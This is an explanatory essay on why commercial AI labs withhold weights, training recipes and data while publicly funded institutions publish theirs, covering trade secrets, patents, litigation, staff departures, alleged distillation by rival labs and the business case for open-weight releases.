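# Why for-profit AI labs and publicly controlled institutions differ on secrecy and release

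## What can be disclosed, and who owns and pays for the developers

Developers of large AI models differ in how much they publish about their work and in whom they let use it. Companies build most frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time, and usually keep secret how they built them. Publicly controlled institutions, such as universities and supercomputing centres, answer to one or more governments for their leadership and budget. They have built weaker models and have often published nearly everything about them.

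The developers of Claude Fable 5.2 and Apertus differ widely in what they disclose. Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released in November 2026, ranked first of 74 models on *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic has not published the model's size, measured by its number of weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and modify it. ApX's online catalogue entry *Claude Fable 5* lists both the size and the architecture of the June 2026 version as undisclosed. In the June version's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic described the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets and text generated by other models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no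 meaningful change in the same part of the card for 5.2. By contrast, when the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, they published its weights, its training code and the means to rebuild its training data.

### What there is to publish

Even Anthropic keeps only some things secret. Its June system card runs to more than 300 pages, mostly test results. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) trace the habit of sorting models into "open" and "closed" to open-source software, where publishing the source code alone provided almost all of the value. They divide an AI system into eight parts (compute, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications and labour) and argue that each can be open to a different degree. A slightly different list is more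 useful for questions of secrecy and release: weights, architecture, training recipe, data, compute, test results, usage and incidents. It includes the last three because a developer can also withhold what it has learned about a model in testing and in use.

Weights matter most, because an outsider who has them no longer needs the developer. A firm or researcher can run the model on their own machines, examine its internals and train it further for a new purpose. They can also remove its safeguards. The economist Daniel Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, also reports the warning that developers may be unable to fix flaws centrally once copies have spread. But weights are of little use without hardware. Nobel and colleagues point out that a model that runs only on a few proprietary clusters of chips remains in effect constrained, even if its weights circulate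 freely.

A model's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how they connect, and how many weights they hold. An outsider can use it to estimate what the model costs to run, but cannot reproduce the model from it alone. Developers that publish weights also disclose the architecture, because nobody could run the model otherwise. Developers that keep the weights secret often withhold the architecture too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which covered 13 companies, gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes size and architecture.

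The training recipe is the methods, settings, data mixture and order of steps that produced the model. Part of it is code, which Nobel and colleagues distinguish from the code that runs the finished model. An expert can learn the model's structure and what it could in theory do from the code that runs it, while the training code lets others replicate the result, check it and perhaps improve on it. A competitor may well value the recipe more than any single set of weights, because it can apply the recipe to its own next model.

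Outsiders who have the training data can check whether the developer trained the model on the same questions later used to test it. They can also look for copyrighted or private material and, given the recipe and enough chips, build a close copy of the model. Nobel and colleagues cite an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open dataset. Outsiders could not have searched the dataset if it had been closed.

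Data can also be partly open. Anyone may download Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, but ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, is free only for non-commercial use, and the owners of much medical and financial data never share it. Developers often filter raw text with smaller, unpublished models, which can introduce biases that readers of the final dataset would not see. A model first learns from pretraining data, a huge amount of web text, and fine-tuning data then shapes it into something like a helpful assistant. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, observes that developers often publish the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data. The index therefore rates the two separately.

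Compute means the chips, hours and electricity that go into training. Disclosing the amount used lets outsiders estimate the cost and energy use of training and judge who else could afford to repeat it, but it does not give them access to the chips.

Test results help buyers compare models, and they show governments and critics which dangers a developer looked for. Readers largely have to trust these results unless someone outside the company can also test the model. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of its June models itself, though it also used external testers. Data on who uses a model and for what would help economists study its effects on work. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can collect this data, but one that gives away the weights cannot observe much of the use. Reports of incidents such as misuse, security breaches and harmful failures help other developers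 look for the same faults in their own systems, but they may embarrass the developer that publishes them or expose it to a lawsuit. Companies disclose least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the Stanford scores.

### From internal use to full publication

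Access to a model is also a matter of degree. At the closed end, a developer uses a model only internally. Most models pass through this stage, and it can matter in its own right. For example, Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos 5, the sibling model of Fable 5, extensively before any customer could.

The next option is restricted release, in which the developer gives access only to selected users, or only through its own servers and under conditions. Anthropic has used both forms for one set of weights. In June 2026 it offered Mythos 5 to vetted partners that defend critical software, and sold the same model to everyone else as Fable 5, with extra safeguards. These safeguards are classifiers, programs that screen each exchange for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on building frontier models, and attempts at distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy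 some of its abilities. When a classifier flags an exchange in one of Anthropic's own apps, an older model answers instead and the app notifies the user. Anthropic kept the same division five months later. Organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity can apply for Mythos 5.2, while anyone can buy Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $40 per million of output (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

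Paid access of this kind only lets customers send text to the developer's machines and receive text back, though it can look open because almost anyone can sign up. The developer can refuse a request, close an account, alter the model or withdraw it. It can also restrict what customers do with the answers. Anthropic's terms, for example, forbid using Claude to develop competing models. Some developers also hide part of the text that the model produces.

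With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the developer loses most of that control and keeps only the licence. Some licences allow any use, while others require attribution or rule out commercial use. A fully open model also comes with its training code, its recipe, and either its data or the means to rebuild the data. Few developers release that much. Björkegren notes that labs that speak of "open source" typically release only the weights, without the code that produced them or a clear account of the training data.

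A developer can also change how much it discloses over time. OpenAI published its first language model, GPT-1, with code and weights. It released GPT-2 in stages, from a small version to the full one, and from GPT-3 on it kept the weights and training procedures of its main models closed. It has since published the weights of a separate family, gpt-oss. Google likewise publishes the weights of its Gemma models but keeps its flagship Gemini models closed. So a company's openness has to be judged model by model.

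### Hiding methods and controlling access

A developer decides both who may use a model and how much to disclose about how it made the model, though people often treat these as one decision. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* scores them separately. A model can earn up to 18 points, with 6 each for availability, data and methodology. Half the availability points are for access to the weights and half are for the licence terms. A model that anyone may download and use without meaningful limits gets all 6 availability points, but can still miss nearly all of the other 12. A model available only through a normal paid service gets 2 points in total if its developer discloses nothing else.

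The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights, yet scored only 32 and 26 out of 100 on Stanford's transparency index. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral 7B in 2023 but would not describe its training data. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, cited "the highly competitive nature of the field". Meta did the reverse with its first Llama model in February 2023. It published the code and the training details, but gave the weights only to researchers and officials whose applications it had approved. Someone leaked the weights a week later. Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down, and in July it put Llama 2 online for anyone to download.

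The Llama leak suggests that control over access to a model is easier to lose than secrecy about methods. Once a single copy leaks, the developer cannot regain control. A published method cannot be taken back either, but an outsider still needs chips, data and people to use it.

It is hard to infer a lab's motives from its decision to release or withhold a model. When OpenAI began to hold models back, it said they might be powerful enough to do harm, for instance in influence campaigns. Other observers noticed that it became more secretive just as the models were becoming economically useful. Both explanations could be true. Artificial Analysis (2025), explaining its openness scores, accepts both competition and safety as possible reasons for not sharing, and outsiders see the same result in either case.

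### Owners, funders, managers and staff

A developer's ownership, funding, control and staff rewards are separate facts, but explaining its secrecy with "because it is a company" conflates them. Ownership is the legal claim on its assets and profits. Funding is the source of its money for chips and salaries, which may be investors, customers, a parent company, donors or taxpayers. Control is the power to appoint its leadership and settle a disputed release. Staff rewards may be salary and shares, or publications, promotion and a reputation in the field.

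The parties that own, control and fund an AI developer are often different. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, although other people own most of the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given bodies other than their ordinary investors a role in choosing directors. The US government owns Argonne National Laboratory, but a company set up by the University of Chicago runs it under contract. Hugging Face, a private company, coordinated the research collaboration that produced BLOOM, a fully documented language model from 2022 that was trained on a French public supercomputer. Public money therefore supported an open project even though no government owned the developer.

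Staff rewards can work against the other three factors, favoring openness in companies and secrecy in universities. Academics advance largely by publishing, and many still want to publish when they move to industry. Nobel and colleagues say Meta released Llama partly to help recruit researchers, who could be more public about their advances there. A professor with shares in a start-up has some reason to prefer secrecy.

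A company is "public" in the stock-market sense if anyone can buy its shares. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company legally required to balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Neither answers to a government the way a state university does.

| Type of developer | Example | Owner | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned company | Mistral AI (France) | Founders, staff and investors | Investment and sales |
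| Public benefit corporation | Anthropic (US) | Shareholders | Investment and sales |
| Division of a listed company | Google DeepMind (UK and US) | Alphabet | The parent's revenue |
| Nonprofit | Allen Institute for AI, maker of OLMo (US) | No shareholders | Donations and grants |
| State-owned company | China Telecom, maker of TeleChat (China) | Mainly the Chinese state | Telephone and internet customers |
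| Public university or supercomputing centre | ETH Zurich, co-developer of Apertus (Switzerland) | Swiss Confederation | Federal budget |
| National laboratory | Argonne, developer of AuroraGPT (US) | US Department of Energy | Federal budget |

China Telecom is hard to classify. It is state-owned, but it sells services and has competitors, so it may have both commercial and state reasons for secrecy. The Allen Institute is also hard to classify, because it is neither a business nor under public control. It publishes about as fully as any university.

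None of the developers in the bottom four rows has a frontier model. The strongest models of late 2026 come from companies, and so do all the models on Artificial Analysis' chart of leading models' scores against cost, which names sixteen developers. This limits what a comparison of companies with public institutions can prove. Anthropic and Google have had to decide what to do with models that rivals would pay a lot to copy and that might help someone build a weapon, and ETH Zurich has not faced that decision. Its openness with Apertus shows how a public institution some way behind the leaders has acted, and there is not yet a public laboratory comparable to Anthropic.

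## How secrecy protects a company's return

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the researcher Josh You put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. Some of this money pays for running models for customers, and some pays for research, including many experiments that produce nothing useful. The company has to earn back the cost of that research from its customers, which is hard if competitors can learn the same things for much less.

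### Costly to find, cheap to copy

Knowledge can be very expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to reuse, a problem Kenneth Arrow described in 1962 in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Suppose a lab spends $500 million on experiments before it finds a way to train models at half the usual cost. A rival that reads about the method in a paper gets the same saving for a few engineers' time. If the two then compete on price, the saving goes to their customers, and the first lab never recovers its $500 million. Investors who foresee this will not fund the experiments.

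Arrow also saw that knowledge is hard to sell. A buyer cannot judge what a method is worth until someone explains it, and then the buyer no longer needs to pay. This may be one reason AI labs sell answers from their models rather than the methods for building those models.

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), David Teece asked why inventors so often lose the market to imitators. One of his examples was the British company EMI, which introduced its CT scanner in the United States in 1973 and had left the business eight years later. Teece's explanation rests partly on appropriability, the degree to which an innovator can capture the value of its innovation before imitators do, and partly on complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to profit. For a scanner these included a sales force and trained service staff, and for an AI model they include chips, cloud capacity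 and customers.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply Teece's scheme to generative AI in *Old Moats for New Models*. They judge that the leading developers can keep a good deal of the return on their innovations for now, mainly because so much of the knowledge is secret or tacit. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing the work and struggle to write down, such as a feel for which settings will keep a training run stable. They compare generative AI to early genetic engineering, where the science was public but newcomers still had to learn the craft by working with its pioneers.

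They doubt that this will keep competitors out for long. They think complementary assets will decide who dominates the industry, as happened in earlier industries. Competitors understood the technology behind Google's search engine and Amazon's shop well enough, but both companies kept their customers. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the synthetic insulin market two decades after the patents on their formulations expired.

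That argument concerns the structure of the market over many years. A company deciding whether to publish a method this month can have a more immediate reason to keep it secret, because even a lead that is certain to end can be worth a lot while it lasts.

### Trade secrets and patents

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, even if they came up with it independently, usually for 20 years from the filing date. In return, the owner must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. Patent offices normally publish the application after 18 months.

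Patenting is a poor bargain for most AI methods. The owner may not get the patent at all. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable, and Azoulay and colleagues think that much machine learning research may fail for that reason. They add that the field moves faster than patent examiners. A patent is also hard to enforce against a secretive rival, because a finished model shows few traces of how it was trained, and the patent's owner may never find out that a competitor used the method. An American patent also does not stop a lab from training a model in China.

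The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, shows how little a patent can matter in AI. Google's researchers described it in a public paper in 2017, and Google obtained a US patent on it in 2019. OpenAI still built its GPT models on the design. Companies continue to file AI patents, but Azoulay and colleagues compare them to lottery tickets, cheap enough to buy even though most will be worth little.

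A company can protect a trade secret without filing or publishing anything, and the protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the information must have economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot easily discover it. The holder must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A European Union directive of the same year sets similar conditions. For an AI lab, reasonable measures would include confidentiality agreements, limits on which employees can see the code and weights, and records of who has accessed them.

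That second condition gives companies a legal as well as a commercial reason for caution. A lab that lets its researchers discuss a method freely at conferences may lose both the secret and the right to sue over it.

Trade secret law forbids acquiring a company's secrets through theft, bribery or breach of confidence. In January 2026, for example, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. But a competitor may use a secret method if it works it out independently or by studying a product it obtained lawfully. Secrecy therefore gives a company a temporary lead, and the value of that lead depends on how fast others would catch up anyway.

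### When secrecy pays

The choice can be put as a simple inequality. Let p be the extra profit a company makes in each month that it stays ahead. Let Ts be the number of months its lead will last if it keeps a method secret, and Td the number if it discloses the method. Let B be everything the company gains by disclosing, such as goodwill, easier recruitment and the savings from not having to guard the secret. Secrecy pays when

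p × (Ts − Td) > B

In a hypothetical case, a company's lead earns it $200 million a month in extra profit and would last eight months under secrecy but three under disclosure. Secrecy therefore protects five months of extra profit, or $1 billion. Disclosure would bring in $150 million of other benefits, so the company is $850 million better off keeping its work secret.

The answer changes when secrecy adds less than three quarters of a month to the lead, since $150 million divided by $200 million is 0.75. Several quite different situations can bring that about or have the same effect:

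| Situation (invented figures) | Ts | Td | p × (Ts − Td) | B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 | 3 | $1,000 million | $150 million | Secrecy |
| Rivals soon find the method themselves | 3.5 | 3 | $100 million | $150 million | Disclosure |
| Customers stay even when rivals know the method | 8 | 7.5 | $100 million | $150 million | Disclosure |
| The lead earns only $20 million a month | 8 | 3 | $100 million | $150 million | Disclosure |

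The length of the lead does not matter in itself. In the third row, the company leads by eight months but should still publish, because its complementary assets would protect it almost as well as secrecy does. The fourth row resembles a developer some way behind the frontier, which has little extra profit to lose by publishing.

A lab can rationally keep a secret even when it knows the secret is likely to leak. If the secret in the starting case gets out at once, the company has the same three months it would have had after publishing. Secrecy is still more profitable on average unless the chance of such a leak exceeds 85 per cent.

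Real companies weigh the same things, although they cannot look up these numbers and the monthly profit will not stay constant. In November 2026 OpenAI published a curve of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the decision "took some consideration" because the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He judged that the need for shared safety measures across the industry outweighed this, which in the inequality means that he put B above the cost of a somewhat shorter lead.

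### What rivals would most like to know

A competitor can learn a good deal from a single curve. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a perplexity curve that OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If so, nearly all the progress in between must have come from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. He also saw a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and another from GPT-6.2 to an unreleased model. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the way OpenAI measured perplexity explains part of the curve's shape. If Mowshowitz is right, though, a rival could learn from the curve which parts of OpenAI's work had produced gains and that a stronger model was coming.

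A competitor that stole the weights of an OpenAI model could not learn from them how OpenAI built it. That information is in the training recipe, which is probably worth more to a competitor at the frontier than the weights, since a better model may overtake the stolen one within months. Test results are probably worth the least of the three.

A statement from Anthropic supports this ranking. On 4 December 2026, twelve days after Pachocki's article, Anthropic's chief science officer published the equivalent curve for Claude in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power, has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude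 training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reported. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10^25. If those estimates are about right, most of the far more capable 2026 models took less than five times as much computation to train as GPT-4.

Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Secrecy had evidently kept outsiders from estimating it accurately. A competitor that budgeted from those estimates would have expected to spend more than it needed to, so Kaplan's correction has some value to rivals.

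Outsiders have tried to measure how quickly methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) rates many models on a single scale of capability and compares their ratings with the compute used to train them. According to the research group Epoch AI, the results show that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer eight months behind would need about 30 per cent of the leader's compute to match the leader's model.

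MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much higher rate, 16- to 60-fold a year, by tracking only the models that reached each capability level with the least compute. At that rate, the same follower would need between a sixth and a fifteenth of the compute. Followers can borrow from leaders, so such figures may reflect copying as well as invention. Either way, the compute needed to catch up falls quickly, and disclosing the recipe would make it fall faster.

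Chips still matter, and Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since labs find better methods by running experiments. A university that obtained Anthropic's whole recipe might reproduce some of its results but would struggle to find the next improvement. The competitors with the most to gain from the recipe are those that already have large clusters, namely the other leading companies and perhaps a few governments.

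Anthropic has acted as though its methods are what it needs to protect. In autumn 2026, it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

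Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the redacted evidence included Anthropic's own perplexity figures, though he had no inside knowledge. If he was right, Anthropic hid the figures in early November and published them in early December. The main change in between was that OpenAI had disclosed first. Once one leading company has disclosed something, the others can gain more by joining a common standard and may look bad if they don't.

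### Training data and lawsuits

Apart from competition, companies have a legal reason to hide their training data. They train language models on books, articles and songs that other people own, and those owners could use a published list of sources to identify whom to sue.

Meta's first Llama paper, published in February 2023, listed a collection of books called Books3 among its training sources. That July, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta and cited the paper in their complaint. Eleven days later, Meta released Llama 2 and described its training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The lawsuit came too soon before the release to be the only reason for the change, but it showed other developers that disclosing their sources could help people sue them.

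A company that publishes the sources of its training data can give copyright holders evidence before they have sued. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The judge had found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which US copyright law permits, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. A court had compelled Anthropic to produce the facts about its data in that case. In January 2026 Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic for more than $3 billion over about 20,000 songs, and said they had learned of the downloads through the authors' lawsuit.

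Legal risk can make secrecy the better choice even when disclosure would otherwise bring in more money. In the second row of the table, secrecy protects $100 million of profit and disclosure brings in $150 million. If naming the data sources raises the chance of a $1.5 billion settlement by four percentage points, it adds an expected cost of $60 million. The net gain from disclosure then falls to $90 million, which is less than the $100 million that secrecy protects.

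The same reasoning may help explain why DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral give away weights but say little about their data. But companies rarely admit to this motive, and they may also hide a dataset because it took skill and money to put together.

### How the leading labs came to publish less

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the proportions of its main data sources. Its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, ran to about 100 pages but omitted both, along with the architecture, hardware, training compute and training method. OpenAI attributed this to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to develop and that many other companies wanted to do the same. The report did show that OpenAI could predict parts of GPT-4's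 performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute or less, but it didn't give competitors the method for making such predictions.

Google had a stronger tradition of open publication to give up. Its researchers had published the transformer, and its laboratory DeepMind had published AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the laboratory had made it harder to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces the main details. DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now.

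Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes the same report, in which a former researcher said that the company had come to care more about products and less about the public good. According to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind said that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that researchers learned early under the new process which work they could publish.

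A delay of about six months makes good commercial sense. In the starting case above, rivals catch up in eight months if the method stays secret, or three months after it is published. A company that publishes in month five therefore loses nothing, because rivals who start from the paper still catch up in month eight. It also gets most of the benefits of publishing, only later. These figures are invented, but in general an embargo lasting Ts − Td protects the whole lead, provided the paper does not also reveal what the lab is working on next.

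DeepMind had already done something similar with AlphaFold 3. It described the model in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing the code, then released it for academic use six months later, after many scientists protested.

Such delays harm people outside the company. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, said in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that researchers in many industries would lose access to important work. She found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing another AlphaFold as readily under the new rules. A company has no commercial reason to consider that loss, since most of the people who suffer it are not its customers.

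There is no public sign that DeepMind has dropped the embargo. In November 2026 its staff were contesting a different restriction. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) describes contract clauses that forbid them to criticize the company for life. Such a ban protects a company's reputation but does little to keep a training method from competitors. Google said that it did not apply the ban to former employees and had already changed new employees' contracts, but researchers wanted the old agreements changed too. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported growing frustration among DeepMind's employees in London.

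### How secrets get out

Researchers who leave a lab take their knowledge of its methods with them. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that senior researchers were leaving DeepMind, one of them for Anthropic, and in August Fortune (2026) reported that the company was struggling to keep its top people. By then its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines. A year of stricter publication rules had not kept DeepMind ahead of its competitors, though nobody can say how it would have done without them. The rules may even have made recruitment harder, because many scientists want to publish.

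A confidentiality agreement forbids a departing researcher from handing over code or documents, but it can hardly stop them from remembering which ideas failed. That knowledge alone can save a new employer months of experiments. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Britain enforces them within limits, and *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that DeepMind kept some departing staff there on paid leave for up to a year. A lead in AI may last less than a year, so leave of that length can make much of what a researcher knows outdated before they join a rival.

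Competitors also find things out for themselves. The basic science is in textbooks, as Azoulay and colleagues point out, and a product on sale shows that something can be done. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. It kept the method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, and published the weights and a description of the method. On the invented figures used above, a lead of four months instead of three would still have justified secrecy, but only by $50 million.

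OpenAI said at the time that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, which would make R1 less of an independent discovery. DeepSeek later said in *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples produced by those models, but that the web pages in its training data might contain some text they had written.

The dispute grew in February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the companies mostly wanted to copy Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and working through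 long tasks. DeepSeek allegedly also had Claude grade answers, which would let it use Claude's judgments to train its own model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These are one company's claims about its competitors. Anthropic said it had traced each campaign with high confidence, in some cases with confirmation from industry partners, but it did not publish the underlying records. It also used the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it had long supported and which would hold back the same competitors. It acknowledged that distillation is a normal technique that labs use on their own models, but it objects to companies distilling someone else's model against the terms of service.

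The totals do not show how much the accused companies gained. If an average exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, 16 million exchanges would come to about 32 billion tokens. Apertus, the Swiss model, was trained on about 15 trillion. Distillation on this scale could not replace pretraining, but it could still help a great deal with the later stages of training, where a small number of good examples can make a large difference. DeepSeek showed in 2025 that about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 could make much smaller models far better at mathematics. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are about a fifth of that number, so they might have been useful but can hardly account for a whole model. On volume alone, the case against MiniMax is more serious.

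Anthropic went further and wrote that these labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The figures it published cannot establish that. Distillation also does not reveal a model's weights, architecture or training recipe.

The law offers only limited help. A company cannot easily call its model's answers a trade secret when it sells them to the public, so it has to rely mainly on its terms of service, which are difficult to enforce against a firm in another country. Technical defences, such as Anthropic's classifiers or hiding a model's reasoning, can also get in the way of honest customers. A lab could shut distillers out completely by keeping its best model for internal use, but it would lose the income from selling it.

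## When a company gains from releasing its model

By the inequality above, secrecy is worthwhile only if the profit it protects exceeds B, everything a company gains by disclosing. B can be very large for a company that earns most of its money from something other than the model. Such a company may gain overall from giving away a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

### Free models and paid products

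Two products are complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Cheaper printers, for example, raise demand for ink. A company that sells one product has a reason to push the price of its complement towards zero.

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, and its data-centre products brought in about $115 billion in the year to January 2025. If free models raised those sales by 0.1 per cent, Nvidia would take in another $115 million a year. Since December 2025 it has released Nemotron 3 models with their weights, training recipe and much of their training data. Nvidia may also prefer many small customers to a few large ones, because a small firm that runs a downloaded model has less choice of chips than a large AI company. Google trains Gemini on chips it designs itself, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's.

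Nvidia has kept to this position in 2026. In July its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter from 35 companies that warned the US government against restricting open models too tightly. The signatories included Microsoft, which rents out computing capacity, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla's technology chief describes the campaign in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026).

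IBM sells software and consulting to banks, insurers and other large organisations. It publishes the weights of its Granite models under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any use, and charges for its platform and consulting. IBM gives up little by releasing the weights, because the models are small and nobody would pay frontier prices for them. Its customers often have to explain to a regulator how a system works, which may be why IBM discloses more about its models than any other company in Stanford's index. It also promises to defend customers who use Granite on its platform against copyright claims.

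### Improvements, standards and new users

Outsiders can improve a model they can download. They find faults, publish better ways to fine-tune it and build datasets, and the owner can use all of this in its next model. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) tries to measure this effect. It finds that every 100 additional developers building on a model is associated with a gain of about 0.05 in the quality of the owner's next model, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the estimate is based on only 62 pairs of successive models, and whatever makes a company successful may both attract developers and improve its models.

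Alibaba has probably had the most help from outside developers, who had published more than 150,000 derivatives of its Qwen models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by August 2026. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) cites this count. Alibaba also charges for running Qwen on its own cloud, so a popular free model can bring in paying customers.

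A free model may also become a standard. If developers build their tools around one company's model, they are more likely to choose its next one. OpenAI could benefit this way from gpt-oss, two open-weight models released under Apache 2.0 in August 2025. They work with the same programming interface as its paid models, so developers can easily switch between them. The release also gave OpenAI something to offer organisations that cannot send their data to an outside server.

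OpenAI took a limited commercial risk when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. It said the larger one performed nearly as well as o4-mini, which it was then selling, but two days later it launched the much stronger GPT-5 and kept that model's weights private. Its contract with Microsoft also limits which models it may release openly.

An open model does not seem to remain the standard for long. Meta's Llama was the usual starting point for open projects in 2023 and much of 2024, and then many developers moved to Qwen. Changing models takes work, but far less than moving a company to a new operating system.

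Latecomers can gain users who don't trust their servers by releasing their models. A European or American firm might refuse to send confidential documents to a server run by DeepSeek, but it can download DeepSeek's weights and run them on its own machines. The firm still cannot easily tell whether the model has hidden flaws, but it knows where its documents go. Release also helps Chinese labs because export controls limit how many advanced chips they can buy, and foreign users who run the models themselves supply their own chips.

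The strategy has worked, at least among developers who buy through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models. Chinese open models accounted for 1.2 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30 per cent at their peak in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. They averaged 13 per cent for 2025. Business Standard (2026) reported that by June 2026 the five models that processed the most text there were all open-weight.

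Openness can also help a company hire, as it did for Meta in the Llama years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that giving work away was more a cultural act than a commercial one, and that it made a company attractive to talented people. But a rich company can also attract people by paying more. Meta recruited for its new AI laboratory in 2025 with pay packages worth many millions of dollars, and the lab's first model was closed.

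### Meta's reversal

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, then its best model, and Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so a free Llama would not cost Meta revenue the way a free GPT would cost OpenAI. Apple's rules had also limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. The licence made it harder for Meta's largest rivals to benefit by requiring any company that already had more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission.

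Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. That summer, Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. Zuckerberg also wrote that summer that safety would require Meta to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta released the lab's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 but withheld its weights. *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised the Muse family would later include open models.

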